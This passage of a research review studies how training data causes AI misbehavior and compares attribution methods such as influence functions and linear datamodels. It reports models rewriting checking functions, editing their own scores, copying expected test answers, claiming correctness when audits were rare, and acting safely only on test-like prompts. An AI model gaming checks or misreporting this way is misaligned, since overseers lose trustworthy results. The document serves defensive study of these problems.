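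In the UK study, Olmo 7B appears to show an interaction. Documents alone had no significant effect on it, but with hints and reinforcement learning it scored 10.1% and 14.8% after training on documents, compared with 4.0% without them. Olmo 32B showed no such increase, scoring 5.6% with documents and 6.4% without. The Olmo models with documents had also received different instruction training, and two runs per condition are too few to distinguish a moderate interaction from chance. The evidence for an interaction is fairly good for Llama in one environment, and differences in models and setups could explain the rest.

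### Cheating inherited from a teacher's answers

Training data can contain actual hacks as well as documents that describe hacking, because many developers fine-tune a model on the outputs of a stronger one before reinforcement learning. Developers often don't know the hacks are there.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this with a number puzzle. The model receives one file with a set of numbers and a target, and another with a function that checks the answer. It should write an arithmetic expression that reaches the target, but it can also edit either file. Because the puzzle has a definite right answer, the researchers could count hacks exactly. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept those that passed the check. When o4-mini couldn't solve a puzzle, it sometimes rewrote the check. These attempts passed too, so about 1.2% of the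 remaining examples, fewer than 200, were hacks.

Six of eight models that went straight to reinforcement learning, including Qwen2.5-7B, did not learn to hack. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on o4-mini's solutions left its hacking rate close to zero, but reinforcement learning then raised it to 96.3%. When the researchers removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data and repeated the reinforcement learning, the rate stayed near zero, and the model ended up solving about 78% of the puzzles honestly.

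The model hacked only when it had both the contaminated examples and a reward for hacking, which is strong evidence that the two are complementary in percentage points. Complementarity is less certain on the log-odds scale, because starting rates that all look like zero can still differ by a large factor. The choice of scale hardly matters to the developer, since either cleaning the data or fixing the check would prevent nearly all the hacking.

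Llama 3.1 8B never learned to hack, even after the same fine-tuning, and two smaller models' hacking rates stayed below 20%. In a further test with 2,000 examples in total, small models generally started hacking earlier when a larger share of the examples were hacks. Qwen2.5-3B's final hacking rate also rose, from about 19% when 5% of the examples were hacks to roughly 50% when 10% or 20% were.

The form of the hack may be a clue to its source. Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the checking function, as its teacher had. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone, instead changed the target to a number it could reach. These are different models, so something other than their training may explain the difference. Still, a developer who finds a distinctive trick could reasonably start by searching the teacher's outputs for it.

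The hacking also spread to programming tasks outside the puzzle. On the HumanEval benchmark, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's passing solutions that relied on a hack rose from 3% in the original model to 38% after both stages of training. On harder problems from LeetCode, it reached 14%. Here the models used a different trick, mostly copying expected answers from the visible tests. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit rewards. The percentages are approximate because a language model identified the hacks, and its agreement with human reviewers was only moderate to substantial.

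### Transfer between exploits

In Khalifa and colleagues' study, a single flawed environment led models to cheat elsewhere. Learning to exploit one flawed environment could also make it easier for a model to exploit the next. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a test of this possibility with four "vulnerability games".

In the first game, harmful and harmless prompts came in different writing styles, and models learned to behave safely when a prompt was written like a test and unsafely when it was written like ordinary use. In the second, models graded their own answers, and when audits were rare, they claimed to be right whether or not they were. The third scored summaries by how many words they shared with a reference text, so models produced badly written summaries that scored well. In the last, models submitted code in a file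 that also contained their score, and they learned to edit the score.

Models that had learned one exploit were generally better at others or found them sooner. Fine-tuning a student model on a cheating model's outputs also made the student cheat more. IBM's account supports the direction of these effects, but it gives no rates to show their size.

If an exploit in environment A helps a model find one in environment B, the two environments interact. The model can cheat in B only because B has its own flaw, but A affects how soon the cheating starts. A developer who removes A and retrains for a fixed number of steps might see much less cheating in B and conclude that A caused the cheating. If A only speeds up the discovery, the cheating would return in a longer run because B's flaw is still there, so the measured interaction depends on when training stops.

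When a model trained on some exploits starts using others, much of the spread may come from a greater readiness to use tricks it already knew. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes fine-tuning four models on examples of exploits, then testing them on types of exploit that were not in those examples. The models mostly became more reliable at exploits they could already find when told to look for them. There were exceptions, such as replacing the required functionality with a mock version, which two models managed only after fine-tuning.

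### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's investigation of creature metaphors shows a habit spreading by both routes in a commercial product. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to examine its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include both words in the examination. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming at the time, but a larger one with GPT-5.4 led to a second investigation.

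The first clue was that mentions of goblins were concentrated in one of the personalities ChatGPT offered. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so its responses had, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. The personality's system prompt could have caused this without any training, because it asked for playful language and told the model to enjoy the strangeness of the world.

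OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare the rewards for reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with the rewards for other outputs for the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to outputs with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. Because the comparison was between outputs for the same task, the difference can't be explained by some tasks producing both more goblins and higher scores. Outputs with goblins were probably more playful in other ways too, so the reward may have favored playfulness in general and reinforced the creature words along with it.

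This reward explained the goblins in Nerdy responses but not the other third of the mentions. Because the reward applied only with the Nerdy prompt, OpenAI tracked the words over the course of training with and without that prompt. Mentions grew by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behavior.

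Creature words were so much rarer without the prompt that a chart of absolute rates could easily have hidden their growth in that condition. The parallel growth is consistent with the reward having changed something the two conditions share. But it would also occur if another part of training encouraged creature words regardless of the prompt, and the comparison over time cannot rule that out.

The habit also spread through fine-tuning data. Rewards for a playful style made the creature words more common in the model's rollouts, and OpenAI used some rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Training on those examples made the model still more likely to produce the words. When OpenAI searched the supervised data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It later identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics of the same kind, but found that most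 uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. But retiring a personality only removes a prompt from the product, without changing what a model has already learned or the data for the next one. GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause, never had a Nerdy personality but still used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to add an instruction against them to the Codex prompt. It also removed the reward that favored the creatures from its training process and filtered out training examples containing the words.

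Several kinds of evidence make a convincing case that the Nerdy reward was the original cause. However, OpenAI does not report a retraining ablation, with one model trained without the reward and another without the creature examples, so how much each contributed to GPT-5.5's habit is unknown. By then, either one alone may have been enough to sustain the habit, so removing both was the safer fix.

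The timing of a removal would also change its measured effect. If OpenAI had dropped the reward before the model produced any of the reused rollouts, that would probably have closed both routes. Dropping it later would leave those rollouts in place, and a leave-one-out test would then make the original cause look unimportant.

### Traits hidden in unrelated outputs

OpenAI could filter out the goblins because they appear as words in the text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through text that contains no sign of it. In the setup described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a teacher model is told to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, while doing an unrelated task, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. A student model then trains on the numbers alone. Sometimes the student picks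 up the trait, and it names the cat as its favorite animal and even answers with cat puns.

A search for similar text would miss such a dataset, but retraining without it would still reveal the cause. Developers could choose which datasets to test by recording which model generated each one and looking for the same trait in those models. This could also have helped with the puzzle solutions from o4-mini, where the filter kept solutions that passed the check, including hacks.

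Researchers do not yet know how common subliminal learning is in practice. They have found it in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and in small open models from the Qwen and Gemma families. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. If that is right, the risk may be lower for developers who update all of a model's weights. The results for OpenAI's models cannot show whether LoRA is the cause, because the company does not disclose how its service fine-tunes them.

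## How well additive attribution works on these behaviors

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so developers usually start with a score for each example or dataset that takes less compute to calculate. Most of these scores are additive, meaning that the estimated effect of a group is the sum of its members' scores, but many of the behaviors described so far are not additive. A rough ranking is still enough for deciding where to look first, but a developer who wants to predict the effect of removing data needs the sums to be accurate.

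### The influence function

An influence function estimates how a behavior would change if one training example counted slightly more. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the standard derivation. Let θ be the model's weights and L(z, θ) its loss on example z. Training on n examples looks for the weights with the lowest average loss. Now give one example z a small extra weight ε. The best weights move a little, and at the new minimum the gradient of the whole objective is again zero:

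(1/n) · Σ ∇L(zᵢ, θ) + ε · ∇L(z, θ) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives:

H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The last step multiplies this movement of the weights by the gradient of the behavior φ:

influence of z on φ = −∇φ(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The gradient of the example describes how the example pushes on the weights. The inverse Hessian converts that push into a change in the weights, which is larger in directions that barely raise the loss on the rest of the data. The gradient of the behavior converts the change in the weights into a change in behavior. Because φ needs a gradient, researchers use a smooth quantity, such as the model's probability of giving certain misaligned answers, instead of a count of bad answers.

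Removing an example corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the predicted change is the influence divided by −n. The predicted change for a group is the sum of the predicted changes for its examples, which makes the method additive. The formula takes every gradient and the Hessian from the model trained on all the data and does not update them as other examples are removed, so if removing A would make B more important, B's score does not reflect it.

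The twelve biographical facts considered earlier show how badly additive attribution can fail. Each fact multiplies the odds of the Hitler persona by four. With all twelve, the odds are 4,096 to 1, and the rate is so close to 100% that its slope is almost zero. The slope predicts that removing one fact lowers the rate by 0.03 percentage points, which is close to the true figure of 0.07. Summing this prediction over all twelve facts gives a fall of 0.4 points, but removing all twelve actually lowers the rate by almost 100 points. If φ were the log-odds of the persona instead of its rate, the twelve scores would add up exactly.

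The derivation also assumes that the loss has a single lowest point, which is not true of neural networks, and that ε is tiny, which is not true when a developer removes a fifth of the data.

### Gradient similarity and linear datamodels

For a model with a billion weights, the Hessian has a billion billion entries, so researchers either approximate it, most often with a method called EK-FAC, or leave it out. Without it, the score is the similarity between the gradient of the behavior and the gradient of the example. Some versions use the cosine, which ignores the length of both gradients. A cosine has no units, so it can rank examples but cannot predict a change in percentage points. A developer who removes the top-ranked examples still relies on additivity, because the ranking does not change as examples are removed.

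A linear datamodel uses retraining results instead of gradients. The developer trains many models on random subsets of the data, measures the behavior in each, and fits one coefficient per example or source by least squares. *LinMix* (Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, 2026) states the assumption that the outcome of training on a subset equals the sum of its members' coefficients, plus noise that averages to zero. The method assumes additivity directly, rather than getting it as a by-product of a linear approximation.

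When the assumption is false, the coefficients are still meaningful, but they depend on which subsets the developer sampled. In the earlier example, A and B are environments with flawed graders and C is a tool-use environment. If every run includes each source with a probability of 50%, the coefficients for A, B and C are 15, 15 and 45. If the probability is 90%, they are 5.4, 5.4 and 59.4, close to the leave-one-out effects of 0, 0 and 60. Both sets correctly describe the average effect of adding a source to the kind of mixture that the developer sampled.

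### A retraining test on bad advice

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues at EleutherAI (2026) tested influence scores on emergent misalignment. They used three of Wang and colleagues' datasets of wrong advice, about cars, careers and education, each with 5,900 training examples. In most experiments, they fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B. To measure misalignment, they sampled 10 answers to each of 44 questions and had another model score them from 0 to 9. Answers that scored below 3 counted as misaligned.

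To compute the gradient of the behavior, the researchers weighted each answer by how far its score was from the average for the same question. Aligned and misaligned answers contributed to the gradient in opposite directions, and whatever they had in common, such as being written in English, largely canceled out. They then ranked the training examples, removed some, and retrained 12 times per condition, using four initializations and three orderings of the data. Most attribution studies can't repeat training nearly this many times.

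Training on all the career advice made about 45% of answers misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed this rate. Removing the 20% with the highest influence lowered it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest influence raised it to almost 55%. Repeating the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps constant made little difference.

The influence ranking is therefore informative, and more so than ranking examples by harmfulness. WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text, correctly labeled the advice as unsafe, but removing the examples it rated most harmful had no significant effect. In a separate test with half good and half bad advice, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, better than the influence scores did. Yet removing the examples with the highest influence lowered misalignment slightly more than removing those WildGuard rated most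 harmful, even though fewer of them were bad advice, so an example's effect on the model evidently differs from its harmfulness to a reader.

The ranking was also informative for examples between the extremes. When the researchers divided the examples into ten groups by influence and trained on each group separately, misalignment generally rose with influence, though not at every step. Training on the top group produced a misalignment rate about 20 points higher than training on a random tenth of the data, while the bottom group produced a rate about 20 points lower.

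### Why the ranking is useful and the sums are wrong

The most telling result is how little data the model needed. A random 5% of the advice, about 295 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than the whole dataset. Imagine the dataset split at random into twenty parts and supplied by twenty vendors. Each part is enough to produce the full effect, so removing any one of them does nothing, and removing any nineteen does nothing either. This is redundancy in an extreme form. (It depends on the dataset: 500 examples of insecure code had little effect in the original study of emergent misalignment.)

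Additive scores cannot describe this. Before fine-tuning, the model gave misaligned answers less than 5% of the time, so the dataset as a whole adds at least 40 points. If effects summed, removing a random fifth of the examples would lower the rate by about 8 points, to 37%. The retraining results would also be inconsistent with one another. Removing the top fifth lowers the rate by 5 points and removing the bottom fifth raises it by 10, so their scores would have to sum to 5 and −10. That leaves 45 points for the middle three-fifths, or 15 for each fifth, which is three times the total for the top-ranked fifth.

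A different rule comes closer to the results. It assumes that each example pulls the model toward its own level of misalignment and that the trained model ends up at the average of these levels, so only the composition of the data matters. Under this rule, the rates of 45%, 40% and 55% imply an average level of 65% for the top fifth of the data and 5% for the bottom fifth. The table compares both rules with other results from the study, taking 5% as the starting rate.

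| Examples used for training | Measured rate | If effects summed | If the model averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 80% | about 45% | 37% | 45% |
| Random 5% | slightly above 45% | 7% | 45% |
| Most influential 5% | up to 60% | at most 10% | at least 65% |
| Least influential 5% | about 20% | below 5% | at most 5% |

Averaging describes the results better, but it fails in the last row. The mildest advice still produces a good deal of misalignment when the model trains on nothing else. Averaging also fails for very small amounts of data, since a single pass through 1% of the data did not cause substantial misalignment.

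The least influential examples are the hardest to give a fixed score, because the direction of their effect depends on the other training data. Adding them to the other 80% of the dataset lowers the rate from almost 55% to about 45%, but training on them alone raises it from the starting level. By the criterion of Berrington de González and Cox, no change of scale can remove an interaction that reverses the direction of an effect. The reversal may occur because these examples give bad advice that is milder than the rest. One recommends a beginners' course on Scrum, a way of organizing software projects, to an engineer with 14 years of experience. That is almost reasonable next to an answer that tells a mobile developer to wait for NASA to invite them to be a lead scientist, so it probably moderates what the model learns when the worse examples are present.

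This is how scores can rank examples well but predict poorly. To pass the filtering test, a score only has to rank examples well enough that removing the top fifth leaves less misalignment than removing the bottom fifth. The scores pass by a wide margin, about 15 points. But removing the top fifth still leaves a model that gives misaligned answers 40% of the time. Paulo and colleagues conclude that influence scores are useful for investigating training data but "cannot inform us about possible interactions" between types of examples.

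### Scores that depend on the model

A ranking of training examples by influence that is right for one model may be wrong for another. Paulo and colleagues repeated the analysis on Qwen and Llama models of several sizes. Every model became misaligned, and in each one, removing the most influential fifth of the examples left less misalignment than removing the least influential fifth. But the examples in those groups differed between models. For the advice about cars, the rank correlation between two models' scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. For careers and education, some correlations were negative. Scores from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85.

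Influence scores computed on another model still helped, but usually less than the model's own. Scores from a model in the same family were not clearly better than scores from outside it, and scores sometimes transferred better in one direction between two models than in the other. This is a problem for any plan to clean a large model's data using scores computed on a small one.

The researchers also could not say what makes an example influential. Influential examples tended to be overconfident and plainly wrong, but selecting examples for these qualities changed misalignment less than selecting them by influence. Influence may partly reflect how well the model learns the narrow task. Training on the least influential 20% also reduced bad answers within the subject of the training data, from about 95% to just under 80%.

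### Influence on a concept

An influence function requires something to take the gradient of, and a handful of sample answers can represent a general trait poorly. Kowal and colleagues give the example of a misaligned model that answered a question about revenge with advice on buying a weapon and some remarks about identity checks and privacy. The ordinary influence function traced this answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and restaurants.

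Their alternative, Concept Influence, replaces the gradient of the answer with the gradient of a direction in the model's activations, such as one that represents evil. For the same question, it pointed to data about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. They tested it on two models with four datasets in which half the examples were benign and half were bad: biased opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code, and math solutions with mistakes. In the retraining tests, Concept Influence separated the harmful examples from the harmless ones better than ordinary influence functions did. (Paulo and Jaburi worked on both this study and the EleutherAI one, so the two are not fully independent.)

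Training on only the 10% to 20% of examples ranked worst often produced a more evil model than training on the whole mixture. With insecure code, the model trained on the full mixture scored about 1 out of 100 for evil, and one trained on a selected subset scored about ten times higher. Additive attribution can account for this by giving the benign code negative scores. But benign code has little misalignment to suppress unless harmful code is also present, so those scores would be correct only for this mixture.

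Kowal and colleagues also show that some much simpler scores approximate theirs. Without the Hessian and the way that different inputs share weights, the score roughly measures how much further the training answer's activations lie along the chosen direction than those of the model's own answer to the same prompt. Dropping the model's own answer gives a still simpler score, which took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence. The simple scores did well when the training data resembled the trait, as medical advice and opinions do. On math mistakes, the simplest one sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all. Developers most need help with this kind of distant generalization, and the gradients seem to be worth the extra computation there.

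On real data, the score that takes the least compute worked best. Training a base model on all of OpenAssistant, a public collection of human-written conversations, raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its score for evil from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the safest 5% gave the same instruction-following score, with a score for evil of 0.8. Dropping 95% of the examples therefore caused no measurable loss on the instruction-following benchmark, so useful abilities can evidently be as redundant in the data as harmful ones.

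### Compliance triggered by formatting instructions

The best test of these methods on a behavior that nobody planted is Xiao and Aranguri's study of OLMo 2, which sometimes complied with harmful requests that ended in a harmless instruction. Their score, which they call probe-based attribution, is closely related to the simple ones above. For each of 150 prompts that triggered the behavior, they subtracted the average activations on a refusal from those on a harmful response, then averaged these differences to get a direction for the behavior. Adding this direction to the activations of the model from before preference training raised harmful compliance from zero to 29%, which supports the choice of direction. For every preference pair, they then subtracted the activations on the rejected response from those on the preferred one, and ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between this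 difference and the behavior's direction.

The table lists the rate of harmful responses after each intervention. Without any, it was 7.6%.

| Ranking of pairs | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Swap 3,000 | Swap 12,000 | Swap 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% | 7.7% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Gradient similarity | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% | 6.7% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| Activation similarity | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 6.4% | 6.3% | 1.7% |
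| Toxicity rating | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% | 6.9% | 4.6% | 3.7% |

Removing the 30,000 pairs ranked highest by activation similarity cut the behavior by 63%, and swapping their labels instead cut it by 78%. The method works as a practical repair. Ranking the whole dataset this way cost about $30, compared with $320 using gradients and $500 using a language model's toxicity ratings.

The table is less encouraging as a test of additivity. Swapping the labels of a preference pair reverses its push on the model, at least at the start of training, so if effects added up, swapping pairs should lower the rate about twice as much as removing them. Removing the top 3,000 pairs by activation similarity lowered the rate by 2.5 points, but swapping them lowered it by only 1.3. With 12,000 pairs, removal lowered it by 4.3 points and swapping again by 1.3. Swapping did better only at 30,000 pairs. Xiao and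 Aranguri suggest that the model needs a minimum number of corrected pairs to overcome the noise, which would be a threshold effect.

With the gradient ranking, removing 30,000 pairs left more of the behavior than removing 12,000. If effects are additive, the extra 18,000 pairs must, on balance, have been teaching the model to refuse, so the ranking was wrong about them. Xiao and Aranguri think gradients measure local sensitivity and become unreliable for pairs less similar to the behavior. Chance may also explain some of these irregularities. The error margins cover variation between prompts but not between training runs, and random interventions gave rates from 5.0% to 8.2%.

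They also tried removing whole sources. Some of the 20 language models that wrote the responses were over-represented among the top-ranked pairs. With the best of several rankings, dropping every pair that involved the four most over-represented models lowered the rate to 1.2%, an 85% reduction. This removed at least a quarter of the dataset, since those four models wrote more than 92,000 of the preferred responses, and the study has no control that removes as many pairs at random. The reduction still suggests that scores for individual examples can be combined into a useful shortlist of sources, even if their sums do not predict the result.

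### The strongest case for additivity

Baniecki and colleagues make a good argument that some apparent failures of additive models are failures of experimental design. They study the mixture of web text used for pretraining. Developers often choose this mixture by training many small proxy models on different mixtures, fitting a model that predicts performance from each domain's share, and picking the mixture with the best predicted performance. Earlier methods drew the trial mixtures at random around the natural proportions and fitted nonlinear models.

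LinMix draws the mixtures for its proxy runs differently. Each domain has a cap, set so that the final model will not train on any text twice. For one proxy run, the program puts the domains in random order and fills each to its cap until it has used up the training budget. Nearly every domain is therefore either at its cap or absent. The next run uses the same order in reverse, so it mostly includes the domains that the previous run left out. The developer learns more about individual domains from each run because the mixtures differ as much as the caps allow.

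The researchers tested this with 288 domains, defined by topic and format, and 1,024 proxy models of 60 million parameters. Mixtures drawn the old way were too similar to produce much variation in performance, so neither linear nor nonlinear models could predict it well. The rank correlation between predicted and actual performance was at most 0.39. With the new mixtures, a linear model did as well as the best nonlinear one. In another experiment with 40 domains, every type of model reached a rank correlation of at least 0.94.

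The linear fit also led to better models. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the mixture that LinMix chose from the 288 domains scored 61.5% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, compared with 55.0% for the best earlier method. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the advantage appeared on most of the benchmarks.

This means that a linear model's failure doesn't prove that the sources interact, since the runs may have varied too little. It also fits the bad-advice results better than it first seems to, because LinMix adds up shares of a fixed budget, not amounts of data, and a rule based on shares came closer to describing the career advice.

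### From benchmark loss to rare behaviors

Benchmark performance is an easier target for additive attribution than cheating or misalignment. Baniecki and colleagues fitted their models to bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts the text of correct answers, averaged over hundreds to tens of thousands of questions. This measure is based on log probabilities, so effects that multiply become additive, and averaging smooths out sudden changes on any one question. The rate of a rare behavior has neither advantage. It stays near zero until the model is close to a threshold, then climbs steeply and levels off.

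A developer could avoid part of this problem by measuring the log-probability of the bad behavior instead of its rate. For supervised fine-tuning, that might well restore a good linear fit. Reinforcement learning creates another kind of threshold, because it can only reward what the model tries. Suppose a training run has 100,000 rollouts where a hack is possible. If the model tries the hack once per million rollouts on average, it has only about a 10% chance of trying it during the run. If another dataset raises the frequency to once per thousand, the model will try the hack about 100 times, and each success will make the hack more likely. Changing the scale of the final score can't turn this interaction into a sum of separate effects.

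The tie between linear and nonlinear models is also weaker evidence for additivity than it looks. The 288 domains form 41,328 pairs, and 1,024 runs are far too few to estimate an effect for each, so the nonlinear models may have missed real interactions. The results with 24 and 40 domains are more reassuring because there are fewer pairs to estimate, but an interaction among two or three domains would barely affect a correlation that depends on all of them. Missing such an interaction hardly matters for choosing a mixture, but it may be the entire explanation for one odd behavior.

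Finally, a linear model can fit the sampled mixtures well and still be wrong about the mixture the developer uses. With the caps for 288 domains, a typical domain appears in roughly 18% of the runs. Suppose two sources are redundant, so that a model trained on either one or both shows a behavior at a rate of 60%, and each source appears independently in 18% of the runs. Both appear together in only about 3% of the runs, so the overlap is rarely visible. A linear fit would explain 90% of the variance and give each source a score of 49 points. For a model trained on both, it would predict a rate of 100% instead of the true 60%, and a fall of 49 points when one source is removed, although the rate would not change.

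LinMix's way of drawing mixtures could still be useful for training environments. A developer could train small models on varied selections of environments and measure how often each model edits its tests or misleads a user. But the developer should check the linear fit on separate runs that include nearly all the environments, because they will be removing environments from mixtures like these.

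## Methods that model interactions between data sources

If a linear fit fails on runs that include nearly all the environments, the developer needs a method that can represent interactions. One option is to extend the influence function, which needs only one trained model and its gradients. Another is to train on many selections of sources, as for a linear datamodel, but fit a nonlinear model to the scores. Kernel surrogates and tensor-network datamodels take the second approach, with different assumptions about the interactions.

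### A pairwise term for influence functions

The ordinary influence function makes two linear approximations. To estimate how removing a group of examples would shift the weights, it adds up a separate shift for each example, and it then assumes that the behavior changes in proportion to the total shift. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* keeps the first approximation but models the change in behavior as a nonlinear function of the total shift.

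In the notation used earlier for influence functions, the estimated shift in the weights from removing example z is:

d_z = (1/n) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

For a group S, the estimated shift d_S is the sum of d_z over its members. Expanding the behavior φ to second order around the trained weights gives:

change in φ ≈ ∇φᵀ d_S + ½ d_Sᵀ H_φ d_S

The first term is the ordinary influence estimate. H_φ is the matrix of second derivatives of the behavior, not of the training loss, so the second term accounts for how the slope of φ changes as the weights move. Because d_S is a sum, multiplying out the second term gives one part for each example alone and one for each pair. The part for examples a and b is:

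d_aᵀ H_φ d_b

This is the estimated difference between the effect of removing both examples and the sum of the effects of removing each one.

Suppose φ is a loss that depends on a single weight and equals 100x², where x is the weight's distance from its best value. After training, x is 0.2 and the loss is 4. Removing either of two near-duplicate examples increases x by 0.1 and raises the loss to 9. Removing both increases x to 0.4 and raises the loss to 16. The joint effect is 12, while the separate effects of 5 each sum to 10. The difference of 2 is the pairwise term, which is positive because both removals push the weight in the same direction. The ordinary influence function predicts an effect of 4 for each example and 8 for both. If removing the second example reduced x by 0.1 instead, the separate effects would be 5 and −3, the joint effect would be 0, and the pairwise term would be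 −2.

When the measured outcome is a loss, a positive interaction term usually indicates redundancy, because each duplicate partly makes up for the other's absence. Redundant environments had a negative interaction in the earlier examples because they raised the rate of a behavior, whereas useful training examples lower a loss.

For classifiers, the study derives the sign from the labels. Two similar examples are redundant if they have the same label, but complement each other if their labels differ, because together they show where the boundary between the classes lies.

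### The earlier correction by Basu and colleagues

In 2020, Basu, You and Feizi improved the other approximation. Their correction accounts for how the model's weights shift nonlinearly as a group of examples is down-weighted in training. According to *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, it does not account for how the behavior responds to that shift.

In some cases only their correction helps. Suppose training fits one weight to two identical examples that pull it toward 1, while a penalty as strong as one example pulls it toward 0. The weight ends at 2/3. It would be 1/2 without one of the examples and 0 without both. Let φ be the weight. The ordinary influence function predicts that removing both examples lowers φ by 0.22, but it actually falls by 0.67. The new pairwise term adds nothing because φ is linear in the weight. A second-order expansion of the weight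 predicts a drop of 0.37, which is closer but still too small.

In neural networks, the best weights may not change smoothly as training examples count for less in the loss, so a series expansion of that change can be unstable. Expanding the test loss is safer because it is a smooth function of the weights. Basu and colleagues reported that their correction worked less well on nonlinear models.

### Six retraining comparisons and a selection test

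The researchers compared the estimates with actual retraining in six settings: a logistic regression and a small neural network trained on handwritten digits, similar small networks trained on clothing images and on two regression datasets (one about concrete and one about Parkinson's disease), and a larger network trained on color photographs. In each setting, they built 50 groups of 400 training examples (100 for the small concrete dataset). Each group contained a random example and the examples for which the model gave the most similar outputs. They then retrained the model without each group and measured the change in test loss.

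With the pairwise term, the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was higher than with any other method in all six settings, and exceeded that of the ordinary influence function by as much as 0.67. The ordinary influence function did well on the digits, but its estimates had almost no correlation with the actual effects in the harder settings. Basu and colleagues' correction gave unstable results, and adding it to the new estimator either made little difference or made the estimates substantially worse.

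The groups were deliberately difficult for additive methods because their members were similar, so the advantage would probably be smaller for random groups. Rank correlation also does not measure whether the estimated changes in loss are the right size.

To choose new training data, the researchers used the same formula in reverse. Their algorithm starts from an empty set and repeatedly adds the example with the best score, which is its estimated effect on the target minus a penalty for overlap with the examples already chosen. For each of seven tasks, they selected 13,534 examples this way, or 5% of a pool of about 270,000, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on them. The table lists three of the tasks and the average over all seven.

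| Selection method | Grade-school math (GSM8K) | Algebra problems (AQuA) | Reading (SQuAD) | Average of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.8 | 24.7 | 75.8 | 63.0 |
| Ordinary influence function | 19.4 | 20.6 | 76.9 | 57.3 |
| Gradient similarity (LESS) | 41.8 | 8.8 | 76.7 | 61.2 |
| Similar hidden states (RDS+) | 58.4 | 24.7 | 57.6 | 61.1 |
| Similar text embeddings (NV-Embed) | 58.0 | 8.4 | 76.5 | 61.8 |
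| Influence with pairwise term | 52.7 | 30.9 | 79.9 | 66.9 |

The method with the pairwise term was best on five of the seven tasks and beat random selection on all of them. The most informative comparison is with the ordinary influence function, which differs only in lacking that term. The term adds almost no computation. Both methods took about 31 GPU-hours, nearly all for a short initial training run and computing gradients.

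An experiment with handwritten digits suggests why ordinary influence did worse than chance. When it was used to choose small sets, the examples came from only a few of the ten digits. Adding the pairwise term made the sets as varied as random ones. The Llama result may therefore come mostly from variety. The language-model test did not include a method that combines ordinary influence with a generic penalty for similarity, which might have done as well. It also did not check the estimated interactions between particular examples, which a developer would need to trace a behavior.

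### Why a local expansion can miss a threshold

The formula uses the slope and curvature of φ at one point, the fully trained model. If a behavior switches on at a threshold and the trained model is well past it, the slope and curvature are both close to zero, so the formula cannot predict the drop in φ at the threshold.

In the example of the twelve biographical facts, the first-order estimate for removing all twelve was a fall of 0.4 percentage points. Adding the second-order term increases this to 3.8 points, but the true fall is almost 100, so the correction is still useless for this question. Using the log-odds as φ would fix this case.

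In reinforcement learning, an influence estimate can miss an interaction on any scale, because removing one environment can change the rollouts in another. In the example of two flawed graders, A and B, and a tool-use environment, C, a model trained on all three environments edits tests during its rollouts in A, and the gradients from those rollouts reinforce the editing. Without C, the rollouts in A would contain no such edits. The influence formula uses only the recorded rollouts, so it can subtract C's gradients but leaves A's rewarded edits in place. The estimated effect of removing C may therefore be small.

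### Kernel surrogates

Nonlinear datamodels avoid a local expansion of the behavior by learning from the scores of many different selections. Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, describe each selection of training tasks as an inclusion vector, a list with a 1 for every included task and a 0 for every other. They measure the similarity of two selections s and t with a radial kernel, which depends only on the distance between the vectors:

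k(s, t) = exp(−γ · number of tasks on which s and t differ)

With ten tasks and the default γ of 1/10, two selections that differ in one task have a similarity of 0.90, and two that differ in five have a similarity of 0.61. The predicted score of a new selection is a weighted sum of its similarities to the selections already scored:

g(s) = θ₁·k(s₁, s) + θ₂·k(s₂, s) + … + θₘ·k(sₘ, s)

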